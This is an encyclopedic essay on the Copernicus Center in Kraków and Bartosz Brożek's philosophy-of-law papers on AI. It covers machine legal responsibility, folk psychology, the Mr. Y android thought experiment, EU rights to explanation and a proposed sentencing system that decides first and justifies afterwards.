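# AI, law and machine responsibility in the work of the Copernicus Center, Kraków

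## The centre in Kraków and the theory of law behind its work on AI

The Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies is a research centre in Kraków, Poland, whose work combines philosophy with the natural and cognitive sciences. Most of its work is not about artificial intelligence, but a few philosophers of law in and around it, above all Bartosz Brożek, have written papers on AI that go against common opinion. They hold that a machine acting on its own cannot at present be legally responsible for what it does, and that the opacity of algorithms is not the real problem with letting them decide legal cases. Both conclusions come from the same theory of how ordinary people understand minds and actions, and how far law depends on that understanding.

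### The centre and its people

In March 2008 Michał Heller, a Catholic priest, philosopher and cosmologist, won the Templeton Prize, an award for research that joins scientific and spiritual questions. He gave all the prize money, 1.6 million US dollars according to Polish Science's *Rev. Prof. Michał Heller becomes the laureate of the Erazm and Anna Jerzmanowski Award*, to found the centre. Kwiatek (2012), in *Historia Centrum Kopernika Badań Interdyscyplinarnych w Krakowie*, an insider's history of the centre, reports that the Jagiellonian University and the Pontifical University of John Paul II, both in Kraków, approved the plan in June 2008. The centre opened as their joint unit on 2 October, with Heller as its first director.

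The centre has its roots in monthly seminars that scientists and philosophers held in the 1970s and 1980s. Karol Wojtyła, then archbishop of Kraków and later Pope John Paul II, had first invited them to the archbishops' residence. At their height the seminars drew more than two hundred people. A small institute grew out of them, with the motto "philosophy in science", meaning that philosophers should work in close contact with the sciences.

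The centre has studied law since its first year, when one of its eleven research groups worked on the biological foundations of law and ethics and ran a blog called BioLAWgy. In September 2011 a two-million-dollar project on the limits of scientific explanation started with money from the John Templeton Foundation. Brożek, by then deputy director, managed it. One of its three groups, "Mind and Normativity", looked for the biological basis of people's capacity to follow norms and make moral decisions. The foundation describes the subject as evolution and the emergence of "the normative mind". The later papers on AI continue this approach, drawing on psychology at least as much as on statutes to work out what the law can do with a machine.

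The centre is now part of the Jagiellonian University alone. The university's rector was advertising posts there by November 2020, and the National Science Centre (2024), a Polish research funder, calls it a centre "of the Jagiellonian University". Brożek was still its director according to Krzyžanková (2022), a review of his main book in the Czech law journal *Právník*. He has since left the post and is now the university's Vice-Rector for Development, according to Copernicus Festival's *Bartosz Brożek*. The festival's pages differ slightly on who runs the centre today. Copernicus Festival's *Mateusz Hohol* lists Hohol, a psychologist who studies mathematical thinking, as director, but another version of that biography, last edited in April 2026, describes him only as "affiliated" with the centre.

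Hohol's interests are closer than Brożek's to the centre's main work. *Copernicus Center Lab (CCL)*, a Jagiellonian University page from about 2020, lists two main research fields for the lab Hohol heads at the university, neither of which is AI and law: abstract thinking and education, and the scientific study of science.

### The papers on AI

The core of the work is three papers, all co-written by Brożek. In *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, Brożek and Jakubiec (2017) argued that people would not accept a machine as the author of its actions, so a law making it responsible would not work in practice. In *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?*, Brożek and Janik (2019) observed that a machine comes closer than any human being to the ideal agent of Kantian or utilitarian ethics. In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) divided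 the worry about unexplained algorithms into four problems and dismissed two of them, including opacity. The 2017 and 2023 papers appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, and the 2019 paper in *New Ideas in Psychology*.

"The Copernicus Center's work on AI" is a convenient label for a line of thought that Brożek has pursued with colleagues, several of them from the Jagiellonian University's law faculty. In 2017 Brożek listed both the centre and the university's department of philosophy of law and legal ethics as affiliations, while Marek Jakubiec listed only the department. In 2023 Brożek and Michał Furman listed the centre. Jakubiec and Bartłomiej Kucharzyk listed only the university's Faculty of Law and Administration, though Copernicus Festival's undated page *Bartlomiej Kucharzyk* calls Kucharzyk an employee of the centre. The faculty also has AI-and-law research of a different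 kind. Michał Araszkiewicz, for example, models legal reasoning with AI tools there, and Copernicus Festival's *Michał Araszkiewicz* mentions no post at the centre.

Both legal papers had public funding. The Foundation for Polish Science sponsored the 2017 paper through a project called "Law & Neuroscience. A New Paradigm in the Philosophy of Law". The 2023 paper had a grant from the Polish National Agency for Academic Exchange for work on society in the digital revolution. Neither paper lists a technology company among its funders.

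Since 2023, AI has also been a recurring topic at the Copernicus Festival, a free yearly science festival that the centre helped to found in 2014. The theme for 2024 was "Machine", and Karnet's *Copernicus Festival 2024* (2024), a Kraków events guide, advertised talks on how humans relate to machines and algorithms. The last day of the 2025 festival was about AI. In the closing discussion, announced in Copernicus Festival's *Into the unknown* (2025), Brożek and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski considered how AI might change the world and whether people are ready for it. In May 2026, the neuroscientist Anil Seth was scheduled to lecture on whether AI could be conscious, and the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski on AI as a research tool. The main programme in Copernicus Festival's *Katalog festiwalowy* (2026) has no session on AI and law, and lists Brożek and Heller in a conversation about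 complexity in the universe. The festival events are for a general audience and add nothing to the legal arguments.

### Folk psychology and its two levels

A man walks out of a shop, stops, pats his pockets and goes back in. Anyone watching will suppose, without having studied psychology, that he thinks he left something behind and wants it back. Philosophers call this ability folk psychology. The 2017 and 2023 papers define it, in almost the same words, as the ability to ascribe mental states to other people. More fully, it is the set of basic capacities people use to describe behaviour (their own included), explain and predict what others do, and generalise about how human beings act. The papers describe this fuller definition as open to dispute.

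Brożek and his co-authors divide folk psychology into two levels. The phenomenological level consists of the concepts that people use, chiefly belief and desire, but also intention, hope, fear and others. Philosophers call these "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude towards something that can be stated in a sentence, as in the belief *that the wallet is on the counter*. The architectural level consists of the underlying mechanisms in the brain and mind that enable people to ascribe such states. Anyone can list the concepts, but no one can observe the mechanisms by introspection.

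Brożek and colleagues conclude from this that people perceive behaviour only after interpreting it and, because they cannot observe the interpreting, take the result for plain fact. A friend's decision, for example, looks like the product of reasons the friend considered and acted on, whatever went on in the friend's head. Brożek and Jakubiec make the same point about one's own conduct, arguing that even when unconscious processes produce a judgement, the person who makes it will think of it as free and intentional.

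The theory therefore requires only that people cannot help talking and thinking as if free will and intentions existed, not that they exist as things in the world. This avoids an old metaphysical dispute, but it also makes the theory's claims about responsibility claims about what people do, so evidence about people can count against them.

How fixed the scheme is therefore matters a good deal, and Brożek and Jakubiec stress that it varies. Their example comes from the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng, who in 1994 compared newspaper reports of mass murder. Chinese reporters in *The World Journal* wrote that the gunman had recently lost his job, that his supervisor was his enemy, and that he had followed the example of a recent killing in Texas. American reporters in *The New York Times* described a mentally unstable man with a short fuse and a keen interest in martial arts. Brożek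 and Jakubiec conclude that different cultures conceptualise action in "essentially different ways".

That seems too strong for this example. Both sets of reporters were explaining why someone killed, and having an enemy or copying another killer both involve attitudes and aims. The reports differ in which causes they put first, but this doesn't show that the two peoples have different ideas of what an action is. The 2023 paper is more cautious. It accepts the cultural variation but adds, citing the psychologist Paul Bloom, that some of the psychology involved seems to be inborn, in particular a spontaneous distinction between physical and intentional causes. Concepts based on an inborn distinction will change slowly, if at all.

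### Why law has to stay close to it

Brożek and Jakubiec connect this psychology with law through a distinction that the American jurist Roscoe Pound introduced in 1910. Law in books consists of statutes, rulings and other legal documents, while law in action consists of the norms that people actually observe and courts enforce. A legislature can enact almost any rule, but the rule may not govern anyone's conduct. The legal realists, American scholars who wanted to study what courts do as well as the text of statutes, made the distinction famous. Even Hans Kelsen, who treated law as a system of pure "ought", accepted that a legal system binds nobody unless it is by and large effective.

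The paper lists several conditions for a rule on the books to take effect in practice. There must be a need for what the rule is meant to achieve, the means must suit the end, and the rule must have a workable form. The people subject to the rule must also be able to understand it, and the paper's argument depends on this condition.

The law on responsibility uses the vocabulary of folk psychology throughout. Criminal courts ask about *mens rea*, the guilty mind, and about whether somebody acted knowingly, maliciously or with a specific intent. Brożek and Jakubiec use a thought experiment to test how far the law depends on this vocabulary. A party of strict materialists, the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism, wins an election and removes every mental term from the statute book. An offence now requires elevated blood pressure in certain regions of the brain instead of intention, recklessness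 or negligence. The rule on self-defence now reads: "A person whose oxytocin level is elevated is not criminally liable". Brożek and Jakubiec argue that even if the science behind these rules were flawless, the result would be chaos, because nobody could tell from them what to do or avoid, and the rules would forever remain law in books.

The experiment shows that a legal system could not discard the whole everyday vocabulary of action and still guide people. It shows less about single departures from that vocabulary. The theory also covers these, since it requires the legislator not to stray "too far" from how people ordinarily understand responsibility, but it provides no way to measure how far is too far.

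Brożek and Jakubiec's own example of a law that people struggle to understand, tax law, makes the difficulty worse. Taxpayers often cannot follow it without a specialist adviser, but it is about as much law in action as any other law. States enforce it daily, and most people pay. Apparently a rule can work if advisers, officials and judges understand it and everyone else knows roughly what they have to do. Brożek and Jakubiec could reply that responsibility, which they call a fundamental institution that people must be able to comprehend, is more fundamental than tax. That may be right, but it is a claim about how citizens and courts would react to an unfamiliar kind of responsibility, and a thought experiment about oxytocin cannot settle it.

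### How lawyers think, according to Brożek

The same gap between what people do and how they describe it appears in Brożek's account of legal reasoning. *The legal mind* (Brożek, 2020) describes legal thinking as three mechanisms working closely together: intuition, imagination and language. Intuition matters most for the papers on AI. The book's chapter *Intuition* describes it as a fast, automatic faculty that draws on experience and supplies immediate answers. Lawyers have long suspected something similar; the American judge Joseph Hutcheson was writing about the judicial hunch in 1929. Brożek objects that earlier accounts had to rely on an outdated picture of the mind, and he wants to rebuild the idea on current cognitive science.

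In a summary of the resulting view that cites the book, Brożek and colleagues say that most or all of a judge's decisions arrive "as if from nowhere". The processes behind these decisions, they say, are unconscious, come largely from social training, and run on emotional reactions. Argument is secondary. It usually defends a decision already made, and at best has a limited or indirect influence on making it. They contrast this with the textbook image of a judge, whose reasoning has a clear structure, moves from sentence to sentence in algorithmic steps, and obeys classical logic, so that the decision is justified. Among the works they cite for that image is one that Brożek himself wrote with Jerzy Stelmach in 2006.

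Much of this comes from the social intuitionist model of moral judgement, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published in 2001 in "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail". In this model, someone who reads about a massacre condemns it at once, without effort or inference. Reasoning is slow and laborious, and it usually starts afterwards, when the reader looks for grounds to support the verdict. Children acquire moral intuitions by imitating the people around them, rather than simply being born with them. Haidt connected this learning with the basal ganglia, brain structures that also take part in learning movements. A trained moral reaction therefore comes as readily as a practised movement, and people are no more aware of where it came from.

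Brożek and Jakubiec use the model to fill in part of the architectural level of folk psychology, because it describes how upbringing can give people concepts they later apply without thinking. It also makes sense of the newspaper reports. Readers in both cultures condemn the killer intuitively, and each culture then supplies its own kind of explanation. The 2023 paper instead cites Haidt for the claim that people decide first and argue later, and applies it to judges.

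The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom challenged this order in a 2003 reply to Haidt. They argued that people can reason in advance about how to see a situation, or which situations to put themselves in, and so shape their later intuitions. A quick verdict may therefore reflect a good deal of earlier thinking. This objection is especially strong for lawyers, who spend years studying arguments before they have any professional hunches. In Haidt's model, the reasons one person gives can also change another person's intuitions, and a courtroom is organised for that purpose, with two sides arguing in front of a judge who has not yet ruled.

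The 2023 paper also cites evidence about judges, including a 2001 study in which Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found that American judges make common errors such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. This is good evidence that judges do not decide by logic alone, but it falls short of showing that "most (if not all)" legal decisions have no identifiable structure.

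Of the two legal papers, the 2023 one depends more on this part of the theory. It proposes accepting an algorithm's decision when someone can find a good justification for it afterwards, and a large part of the case for this is that human judges already work that way. The 2017 argument would be almost unaffected if Haidt turned out to be wrong about the order of intuition and reasoning, because it needs only the claim that people understand responsibility through everyday mental concepts.

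## The argument that a machine cannot be legally responsible

In 2017 Brożek and Jakubiec asked whether a machine could be legally responsible for its own actions. They used Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition of an autonomous machine. Such a machine reacts promptly to its surroundings, controls its own actions without anyone else directly controlling them, pursues goals and runs continuously. It does not have to learn, talk or seem to have a personality, so a robot vacuum cleaner would probably qualify. Brożek and Jakubiec deliberately chose an undemanding definition so that their conclusion would also apply to far more sophisticated machines.

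Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule about responsibility takes effect in practice only if the people subject to it can understand and accept it.
2. People understand responsibility through folk psychology. They hold someone responsible when they see that person as the author of an action, with beliefs, intentions and free will.
3. The law can hold a company responsible without departing from this understanding, because there are always people behind what a company does. An autonomous machine's actions do not trace directly back to people, so the public would have to see the machine itself as the author.
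4. At present, people who know that something is a machine do not see it as the author of its actions, even if it behaves just like a human being.
5. Therefore a law making autonomous machines responsible would, at present, remain law in books.

The paper states its conclusion more strongly, saying that machines "cannot be granted the status of legal agents". But it also accepts that a parliament could pass a law granting that status, so "cannot" here means that the law would not work.

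### Two positions they reject

Restrictivists say that no machine can ever be legally responsible, because machines lack free will, intention or consciousness. Brożek and Jakubiec answer with an argument from the legal theorist Jaap Hage, who calls it a "realist mistake" to treat intention and free will as things that exist independently of anyone's mind. In Hage's view, people attribute them to one another. When a friend breaks a promise, people assume he acted freely and blame him, but they drop that assumption if they learn that someone forced him. If intention and free will exist only as attributions, a machine's lack of "real" intention or free will cannot rule out responsibility, because human responsibility does not depend on them either.

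Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, which responds to Brożek and Jakubiec among others, gathers psychological evidence for a similar view. In one experiment, people had to choose freely which finger to move when they heard a noise. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's motor cortex caused the movement, but they reported that they had chosen the finger themselves. This shows that people can be wrong about being the author of a movement, but not that intentions never cause anything. Waltermann acknowledges that the stronger readings of such research are disputed. Brożek and Jakubiec do not rely on those readings, since they need only the claim that people attribute intentions without checking.

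Permissivists go to the other extreme and say the law can make anything a legal person or a legal agent, even a stone or a comet. History partly supports this view. Legal systems have denied legal status to slaves and children, and New Zealand has given it to the Whanganui River.

Hage accepts that the law could make machines responsible, and asks only whether doing so would have good effects, for example on how the machine or other agents behave in future. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant also think that machine personhood is possible, because legal personhood is a fiction that does not depend on a thing's inherent characteristics, but they expect it to do harm. They compare an "electronic person" to an investor protected by an investment treaty, who can hold the other party to account under the treaty but is not accountable under it. People with a claim against an electronic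 person could face the same imbalance, and its makers could use its personhood to avoid their own liability. Waltermann replies that the law can hold both the machine and the people around it responsible. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, already has rules for cases with several wrongdoers, and some let the victim claim the full amount from any one of them.

Weighing consequences can show that machine responsibility is a bad idea, but Brożek and Jakubiec think that both Hage and Bryson's group fail to ask first whether people's concepts leave any room for it. The disagreement with Hage may be smaller than it looks. A law that nobody applies produces none of its intended benefits, so Hage could count its failure as a bad consequence. Brożek and Jakubiec add a reason to expect that failure, which better insurance or a register of robots would not remove.

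### Three ways of describing an action, and the case of companies

Brożek and Jakubiec distinguish between the folk-psychological (or everyday), scientific and legal conceptual schemes. If a man takes a wallet from a café table, for example, his neighbours might say that he wanted the money and knew the wallet wasn't his. A psychologist might describe unconscious processes that he could not report, and a prosecutor would have to prove intent. Brożek and Jakubiec consider the scientific scheme "deeper" than the everyday one because it can explain how people acquire their everyday concepts, but they think the law has to rely on the everyday one.

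Their invented Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism tries to connect the law directly to the scientific scheme. The party takes its programme from Patricia and Paul Churchland, philosophers who wanted to replace folk psychology with neuroscience. The failure of its criminal code is good support for the second premise but has little bearing on machines. A statute on machine responsibility could leave intention, recklessness and negligence unchanged for human defendants and add a new kind of defendant, as the law has already done with companies.

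Brożek and Jakubiec admit that the law holds companies liable even though it would be hard to argue that a company has free will or acts "knowingly". They give two practical reasons. Sometimes nobody can tell which individual caused the harm, as when a patient catches an infection that clearly came from a hospital's operations. Companies also usually have more money than individuals. But a company's acts always come from its employees or representatives, even when nobody can identify them. Corporate liability is therefore a "prosthesis" that helps victims get redress faster, and people can accept it without thinking that the company has a mind.

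Criminal law, they say, is tied even more closely to individuals. France and Poland allow criminal proceedings against companies, but only if someone identifies the person who committed the act on the company's behalf. Germany does not allow them, but Waltermann notes that it uses an administrative, "quasi-criminal" procedure instead. So a company can face proceedings even in a legal system where it is considered unable to act or be culpable.

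The comparison's weak point, which Waltermann does not press, is that real AI systems also involve people, who design them, train or configure them, and decide to use them. For Brożek and Jakubiec, it is enough in the hospital case that some human being was involved, even if nobody can say who. By that standard, a delivery robot's accident also traces back to people. They could instead require that a person performed the harmful act, but some of the harms that companies cause would fail that test too. An infection, for example, may result from a ventilation system, a cleaning schedule and a staff shortage, with no single act that caused it.

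Others have argued for the human connection on different grounds. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, object to treating programs as human-like agents and propose a "triadic agency" in which the artefact contributes only causal agency. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily leave a gap where nobody is responsible for an accident, such as a self-driving car hitting someone. Both works make it harder to say that an autonomous machine, unlike a company, acts on its own, though neither is a reply to Brożek and Jakubiec.

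Brożek and Jakubiec could answer that human involvement somewhere in the history of an event is not enough. When a hospital's staff forget to disinfect a ward, the hospital has failed because they have. But when a machine does something that nobody chose or foresaw, there may be no human failure. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's well-known version of this point, that the more autonomous a weapon system becomes, the less anyone can properly hold its designers, or the officers who order its use, responsible for what it does. This reply works well for highly autonomous systems, but not for everything above Brożek and Jakubiec's low bar for autonomy, since the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner can foresee nearly everything it will do. The third premise therefore holds for only some autonomous machines, but the paper applies it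 to all of them.

### Mr. Y

The fourth premise rests mainly on a story. Mr. Y is intelligent, likeable and always ready to help. His friends feel sorry for him when his hot-headed boss treats him badly. Then they learn that he is an android. His algorithms read faces, estimate how strongly other people feel, and imitate pain, sorrow and happiness. He is also vastly better than his friends at chess and calculation, but has always hidden this from them.

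Brożek and Jakubiec believe that most people would now treat Mr. Y differently. He feels no pain, so there is no reason to pity him, and he sacrificed nothing by helping, so there is no reason to be grateful. He is no more to blame for what he does than a stone that falls on a passer-by. Other autonomous machines resemble people even less, so the same should be true of them.

Brożek and Jakubiec consider the objection that people see intentions even in the movements of simple geometrical shapes, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in a 1944 experiment. They reply that nobody goes on treating a circle as an agent once the episode is over. They also cite a 2006 study by Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz, which suggests that small children readily see robots as living and intelligent but do so less as they grow older. Brożek and Jakubiec take this as a sign that growing up in a culture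 teaches people to exclude robots. That may be right, but the study was about entertainment robots, and the children in it had no machine at home that could hold much of a conversation. Children who do have one may learn something different.

A bigger problem is that the story changes several things at once. The friends discover that Mr. Y is a machine, that he feels nothing, and that he has been faking his suffering and hiding his abilities. A human who had faked his misery for years would lose their sympathy too. Pity and gratitude are also not the reactions that matter most for legal responsibility. A better test would be to have Mr. Y steal a friend's savings, and to ask whether the friend feels betrayed or merely unlucky.

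The story would also read differently if Mr. Y were an android who really felt pain. Many people would probably go on pitying him, which suggests that they lose their pity largely because he has no feelings, and less because he is a machine. Brożek and Jakubiec can answer this objection, which again is not one of Waltermann's, because they say that the ability to experience emotions is part of the everyday idea of an agent, though not all of it. Their conclusion then doesn't depend on which missing feature puts people off, as long as people think that machines lack it.

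Why people exclude Mr. Y affects how long the conclusion will last. Brożek and Jakubiec expect change to take "much time", because the everyday concept of agency would have to evolve. But if people exclude Mr. Y only because they believe he feels nothing, the concept would not have to change. People would only have to come to believe that some machines have feelings, and such beliefs can change quickly, whether or not they are true.

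Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that the friends would be wrong to let feeling decide the matter. On Semler's account, the capacities that count are acting intentionally, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality, and a being with no conscious experience could have them all. This doesn't refute Brożek and Jakubiec, who are describing how people judge, mistakes included. Semler grants that the requirement of consciousness has "a strong intuitive appeal", which is roughly what they need. Their position is still curious, because they reject restrictivism as metaphysics but rely on the public accepting it.

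### A better Kantian than any human being

In their 2019 paper, Brożek and Janik approach the question from moral philosophy, starting with the agents that the two best-known ethical theories describe. A Kantian agent acts on principles of reason, regardless of its feelings. A utilitarian agent chooses whatever produces the most well-being overall. Brożek and Janik argue that no human can be either of these, because both are very abstract constructions, and that a machine can come closer to them than people can. They still conclude that machines should not be treated as moral agents.

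According to Brożek and Janik, actual moral life depends on intuition and varies with culture, and a machine that followed a set of abstract rules would not fit into any particular community's practices. They set two conditions for moral agency, one internal and one external, and find that existing AI systems meet neither. Machines fail the internal condition because emotion does not drive their behaviour. The external condition appears to be that others accept the machine as a moral agent. Brożek and Janik connect the two conditions, and expect that the better machines become at taking part in moral practices, the more likely people will be to accept them as moral agents.

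In 2017, Brożek and Jakubiec said they were describing how people decide who counts as an agent, whereas Kantians and utilitarians offer criteria for who ought to count. The 2019 paper adds that a machine could come close to meeting those criteria and still not count as an agent.

The internal condition is harder to reconcile with the 2017 paper's account of agency as something people attribute. On that account, what drives a machine's behaviour should matter only in so far as it affects what people think of the machine. Mr. Y is also a problem for the prediction about recognition, because he takes part in social life so well that nobody suspects him, and people still reject him when they find out. Brożek and Janik could reply that imitating emotion is not full participation. But then recognition would depend on whether people believe the emotion is real, and better behaviour alone would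 not secure it.

### Would such a law really fail?

Brożek and Jakubiec present their claim as "descriptive and conceptual" and accept that it may stop being true. People once treated animals, rivers and volcanoes as actors in social life, and may one day treat robots the same way. The paper also gives evidence that Chinese and American newspapers explain a killing differently, which makes the claim depend on place as well as time. If cultures have different concepts of action, a law on machine responsibility could fail in one country and work in another. Brożek and Jakubiec refer to "our" folk psychology without saying whose they mean.

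Waltermann mainly objects that nobody has shown that such a law would fail. Whether it would was still an open empirical question in 2021, and Waltermann guesses that it could work, because people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, and because law influences how they see the world. Waltermann slightly misreads Brożek and Jakubiec as arguing about what the law should do, when they only predict what would happen. But the objection is just as damaging to a prediction, and Waltermann's second reason is a particular problem for Brożek and Jakubiec, because they treat folk psychology as something the legislator has to adapt to. If new laws can change folk psychology, a statute that seemed absurd at first might create the understanding it depends on.

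Some of Waltermann's historical examples support the same conclusion. Medieval courts held animals criminally responsible. Until 1957 a married woman in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without her husband's consent, and this rule was law in action, although her neighbours surely knew that she had beliefs and intentions. Brożek and Jakubiec could answer that it is easier for the law to ignore an agent everyone can see than to invent one nobody sees, and that people in the Middle Ages thought about animals differently. The first answer seems right. The second may be right too, but it needs evidence of what those people believed, because otherwise any strange law that worked could count as proof that the folk psychology of its time allowed it.

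The first premise also has a gap between understanding a rule and accepting it. The party's brain-state code fails because nobody can understand it. But "the robot is liable for the damage" is easy to understand, even for someone who finds it ridiculous. When Brożek and Jakubiec turn to machines, they write of "communal understanding and acceptance", and their argument now depends mostly on acceptance. People obey plenty of rules they think are silly, so a lack of acceptance would have to be deep and widespread to stop a court from enforcing this one.

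### Blame and compensation

To show how far the law depends on folk psychology, Brożek and Jakubiec use only legal terms from criminal law, such as guilty mind and specific intent. Much of the law on accidents does not rely on these concepts. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody was careless. Negligence involves fault, but not necessarily a guilty state of mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) summarises another author's argument that courts should treat accidents with self-driving cars as negligence cases, as they would with a human driver. That author cites a standard American handbook on tort law, according to which the defendant's state of mind does not settle the matter and "conduct is everything". A court could then decide whether the car drove as carefully as it should have without considering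 what the car intended.

So it seems that the law could make a machine liable without anyone believing that it has a mind. This objection, too, goes beyond Waltermann's reply, but there is a good answer to it. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but it still picks out someone to pay, usually a person or company that made, kept or profited from the dangerous thing. Ordinary people readily accept that a dog's owner pays for its bite. Applied to a robot, the same idea makes the owner or manufacturer liable and gives no reason to make the robot itself responsible.

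A legislature might still want the machine to pay, for instance from an insurance fund in its name, if victims would otherwise get nothing. Waltermann describes such a gap in German contract law, where a software agent has no legal capacity to act. If the agent breaks a contract and its operator can show that they breached no duty of their own, the other side bears the loss. A victim in that position needs a fund that can pay, and it hardly matters to them whether anyone sees the software as the author of its actions.

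Asaro, in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, warns against separating the two issues so neatly, because legal liability and culpability are closely tied to moral responsibility. A bereaved family may want someone to admit fault as well as pay. Brożek and Jakubiec answer more simply by distinguishing a "real actor" from a "mere legal facade" that makes redress more efficient. An insurance fund in a robot's name is a facade. On their argument, the robot would be a legal person, because it had a legal duty to pay, but not a legal agent. Even if a country set up such a fund for every robot on its roads, Brożek and Jakubiec could still be right that nobody there blames the robots.

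## The argument that opacity is not the main problem with automated legal decisions

When an algorithm decides a legal case, often nobody can say how it reached its result. European lawmakers and judges have responded to this black box problem mainly by giving people a right to an explanation. Brożek and colleagues argued in 2023 that opacity is the wrong thing to worry about, and that people are uneasy because a machine seems to be doing something only a person can do.

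### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. That person can contest the decision and demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Gryz and Rojszczak observe in *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* that the regulation contains very little detail about what this means in practice.

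The Court of Justice of the European Union filled much of the gap in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

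Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, people who believe that an organisation's decision based on a high-risk AI system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, it is therefore likely to have limited effect alongside the GDPR. It could matter more in criminal sentencing, because a separate directive, not the GDPR, covers the prosecution and punishment of crime.

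Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as the administration of justice, those rules start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it in practice before then. The GDPR may also change, as the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on amendments in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

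### The four problems

Brożek and colleagues begin with an imaginary algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. It compares each offender with a database so large that nobody could read it in a lifetime. Its designers know that it looks for patterns, for example that highly intelligent offenders without steady work are more likely to reoffend. The **opacity problem** is that they don't know which pattern led to a particular sentence, or by what steps.

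The paper dismisses the objection that algorithms are opaque by comparing them with a judge. Nobody knows which pattern a judge's decision rests on either, because the processes behind it are mostly unconscious. Psychologists are still trying to work out how, in general, the mind finds patterns, whereas engineers know how the algorithm does because they designed it. Brożek and colleagues conclude that the mind is much more of a black box than the machine, yet nobody rejects a judge's ruling for that reason.

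They attribute the difference to the **strangeness problem**. In folk psychology, a judge's decision looks like the transparent product of beliefs and reasons, and folk psychology cannot account for a decision made without a mind. Cars and telephones were also strange at first, but they never appeared to make decisions. Brożek and colleagues therefore expect this strangeness to last, at least while people know that a "soulless" algorithm is making the decision. Mr. Y's friends reacted similarly when they learned what he was.

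The **unpredictability problem** comes from people's need for certainty. Brożek and colleagues imagine a needlessly complex learning system that adds two numbers between 1 and 100 and has never made a mistake. Nobody would question it, because it gives the answers people expect. But people use machine learning to find what they would have missed, so its most valuable answers may be surprising. Brożek and colleagues consider this tension real, but think a good justification can ease it. Their example is less helpful than it looks. People may trust the adding system because anyone can check a sum, and no similar check exists for the right length of a prison sentence.

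The **justification problem** arises if a decision is justified by how someone reached it, a view the paper associates with Kant. On that view, a decision that nobody can trace has no justification. Brożek and colleagues reject this view and accept ex post justification, in which the reasons may come after the decision, as they think judges' reasons mostly do. This removes the problem only for readers who also reject the Kantian view.

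They also concede that explainability is valuable. They want an algorithm's users, and people whose interests it affects, to have an understandable description of how it works, even if a simplified one, because only specialists can understand a sophisticated algorithm. But they see no need to demand more explainability from algorithms than from people, as long as the algorithms perform no worse. They would judge explanations mainly by whether people understand and trust them. This test is risky because people may also trust an inaccurate explanation, which doesn't help someone looking for a mistake.

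### A system that decides first and argues afterwards

The paper proposes a system with two parts, modelled on its picture of a judge:

1. An "intuitive" module, which has learned from past cases, proposes a decision.
2. A "rational" module, which contains legal rules in a formal logic, takes the proposal as given and searches backwards for rules and facts that would support it.
3. If the search succeeds, the system issues the decision together with the justification.
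4. If the search fails, for instance because it runs into a contradiction, the system cannot simply accept the proposal. It either vetoes it and asks the intuitive module for another, or modifies it and tests the new version.

The logic could be "defeasible", meaning that a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. This suits law, where most rules have exceptions. Brożek and colleagues compare the backward search to what the Greek mathematician Pappus called analysis, which assumes the problem is solved and works back to something already known.

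They only "envisaged" this system, and nobody seems to have built it. The paper cites a 2021 model by Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma that resembles the second step. The model treats a learning system's training data as precedents and uses them to argue for the system's output, but it has no way to send a bad output back.

Other recent systems derive the decision from formal rules. In *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025), William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme used a language model to translate tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program, and a separate solver then calculated the tax. The derivation in such a system both justifies and explains the result, although the translation may still contain mistakes. The method suits tax because the rules usually lead to a single amount. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*,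 Linna and Linna (2025) found that combining learning with formal rules helps with narrow problems but falls short where judges have discretion. Sentencing involves a lot of discretion, so a module that learns from past cases is more useful there.

### A sentencing example

The law, people and numbers in this example are invented. Burglary carries one to five years in prison. The maximum rises to seven and a half years if the burglar finished a prison sentence for a similar crime within the past five years. If the burglar broke in at night and has an earlier conviction, the court should impose at least three years.

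Leon broke into a house at night. He left prison seven years ago, after serving a sentence for another burglary. The intuitive module proposes a six-year sentence because his file resembles those of repeat burglars who received similar sentences. The rational module works backwards from that proposal. Six years is lawful only under the higher maximum, which applies only if Leon left prison within the past five years. His file shows that he left seven years ago, so the search ends in a contradiction and the system vetoes the proposal.

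The intuitive module then proposes four years, which is below the ordinary maximum. The night-time break-in and the earlier conviction support a sentence of at least three years. The system issues the decision with these reasons. The veto has caught an error that a hurried judge might also have made.

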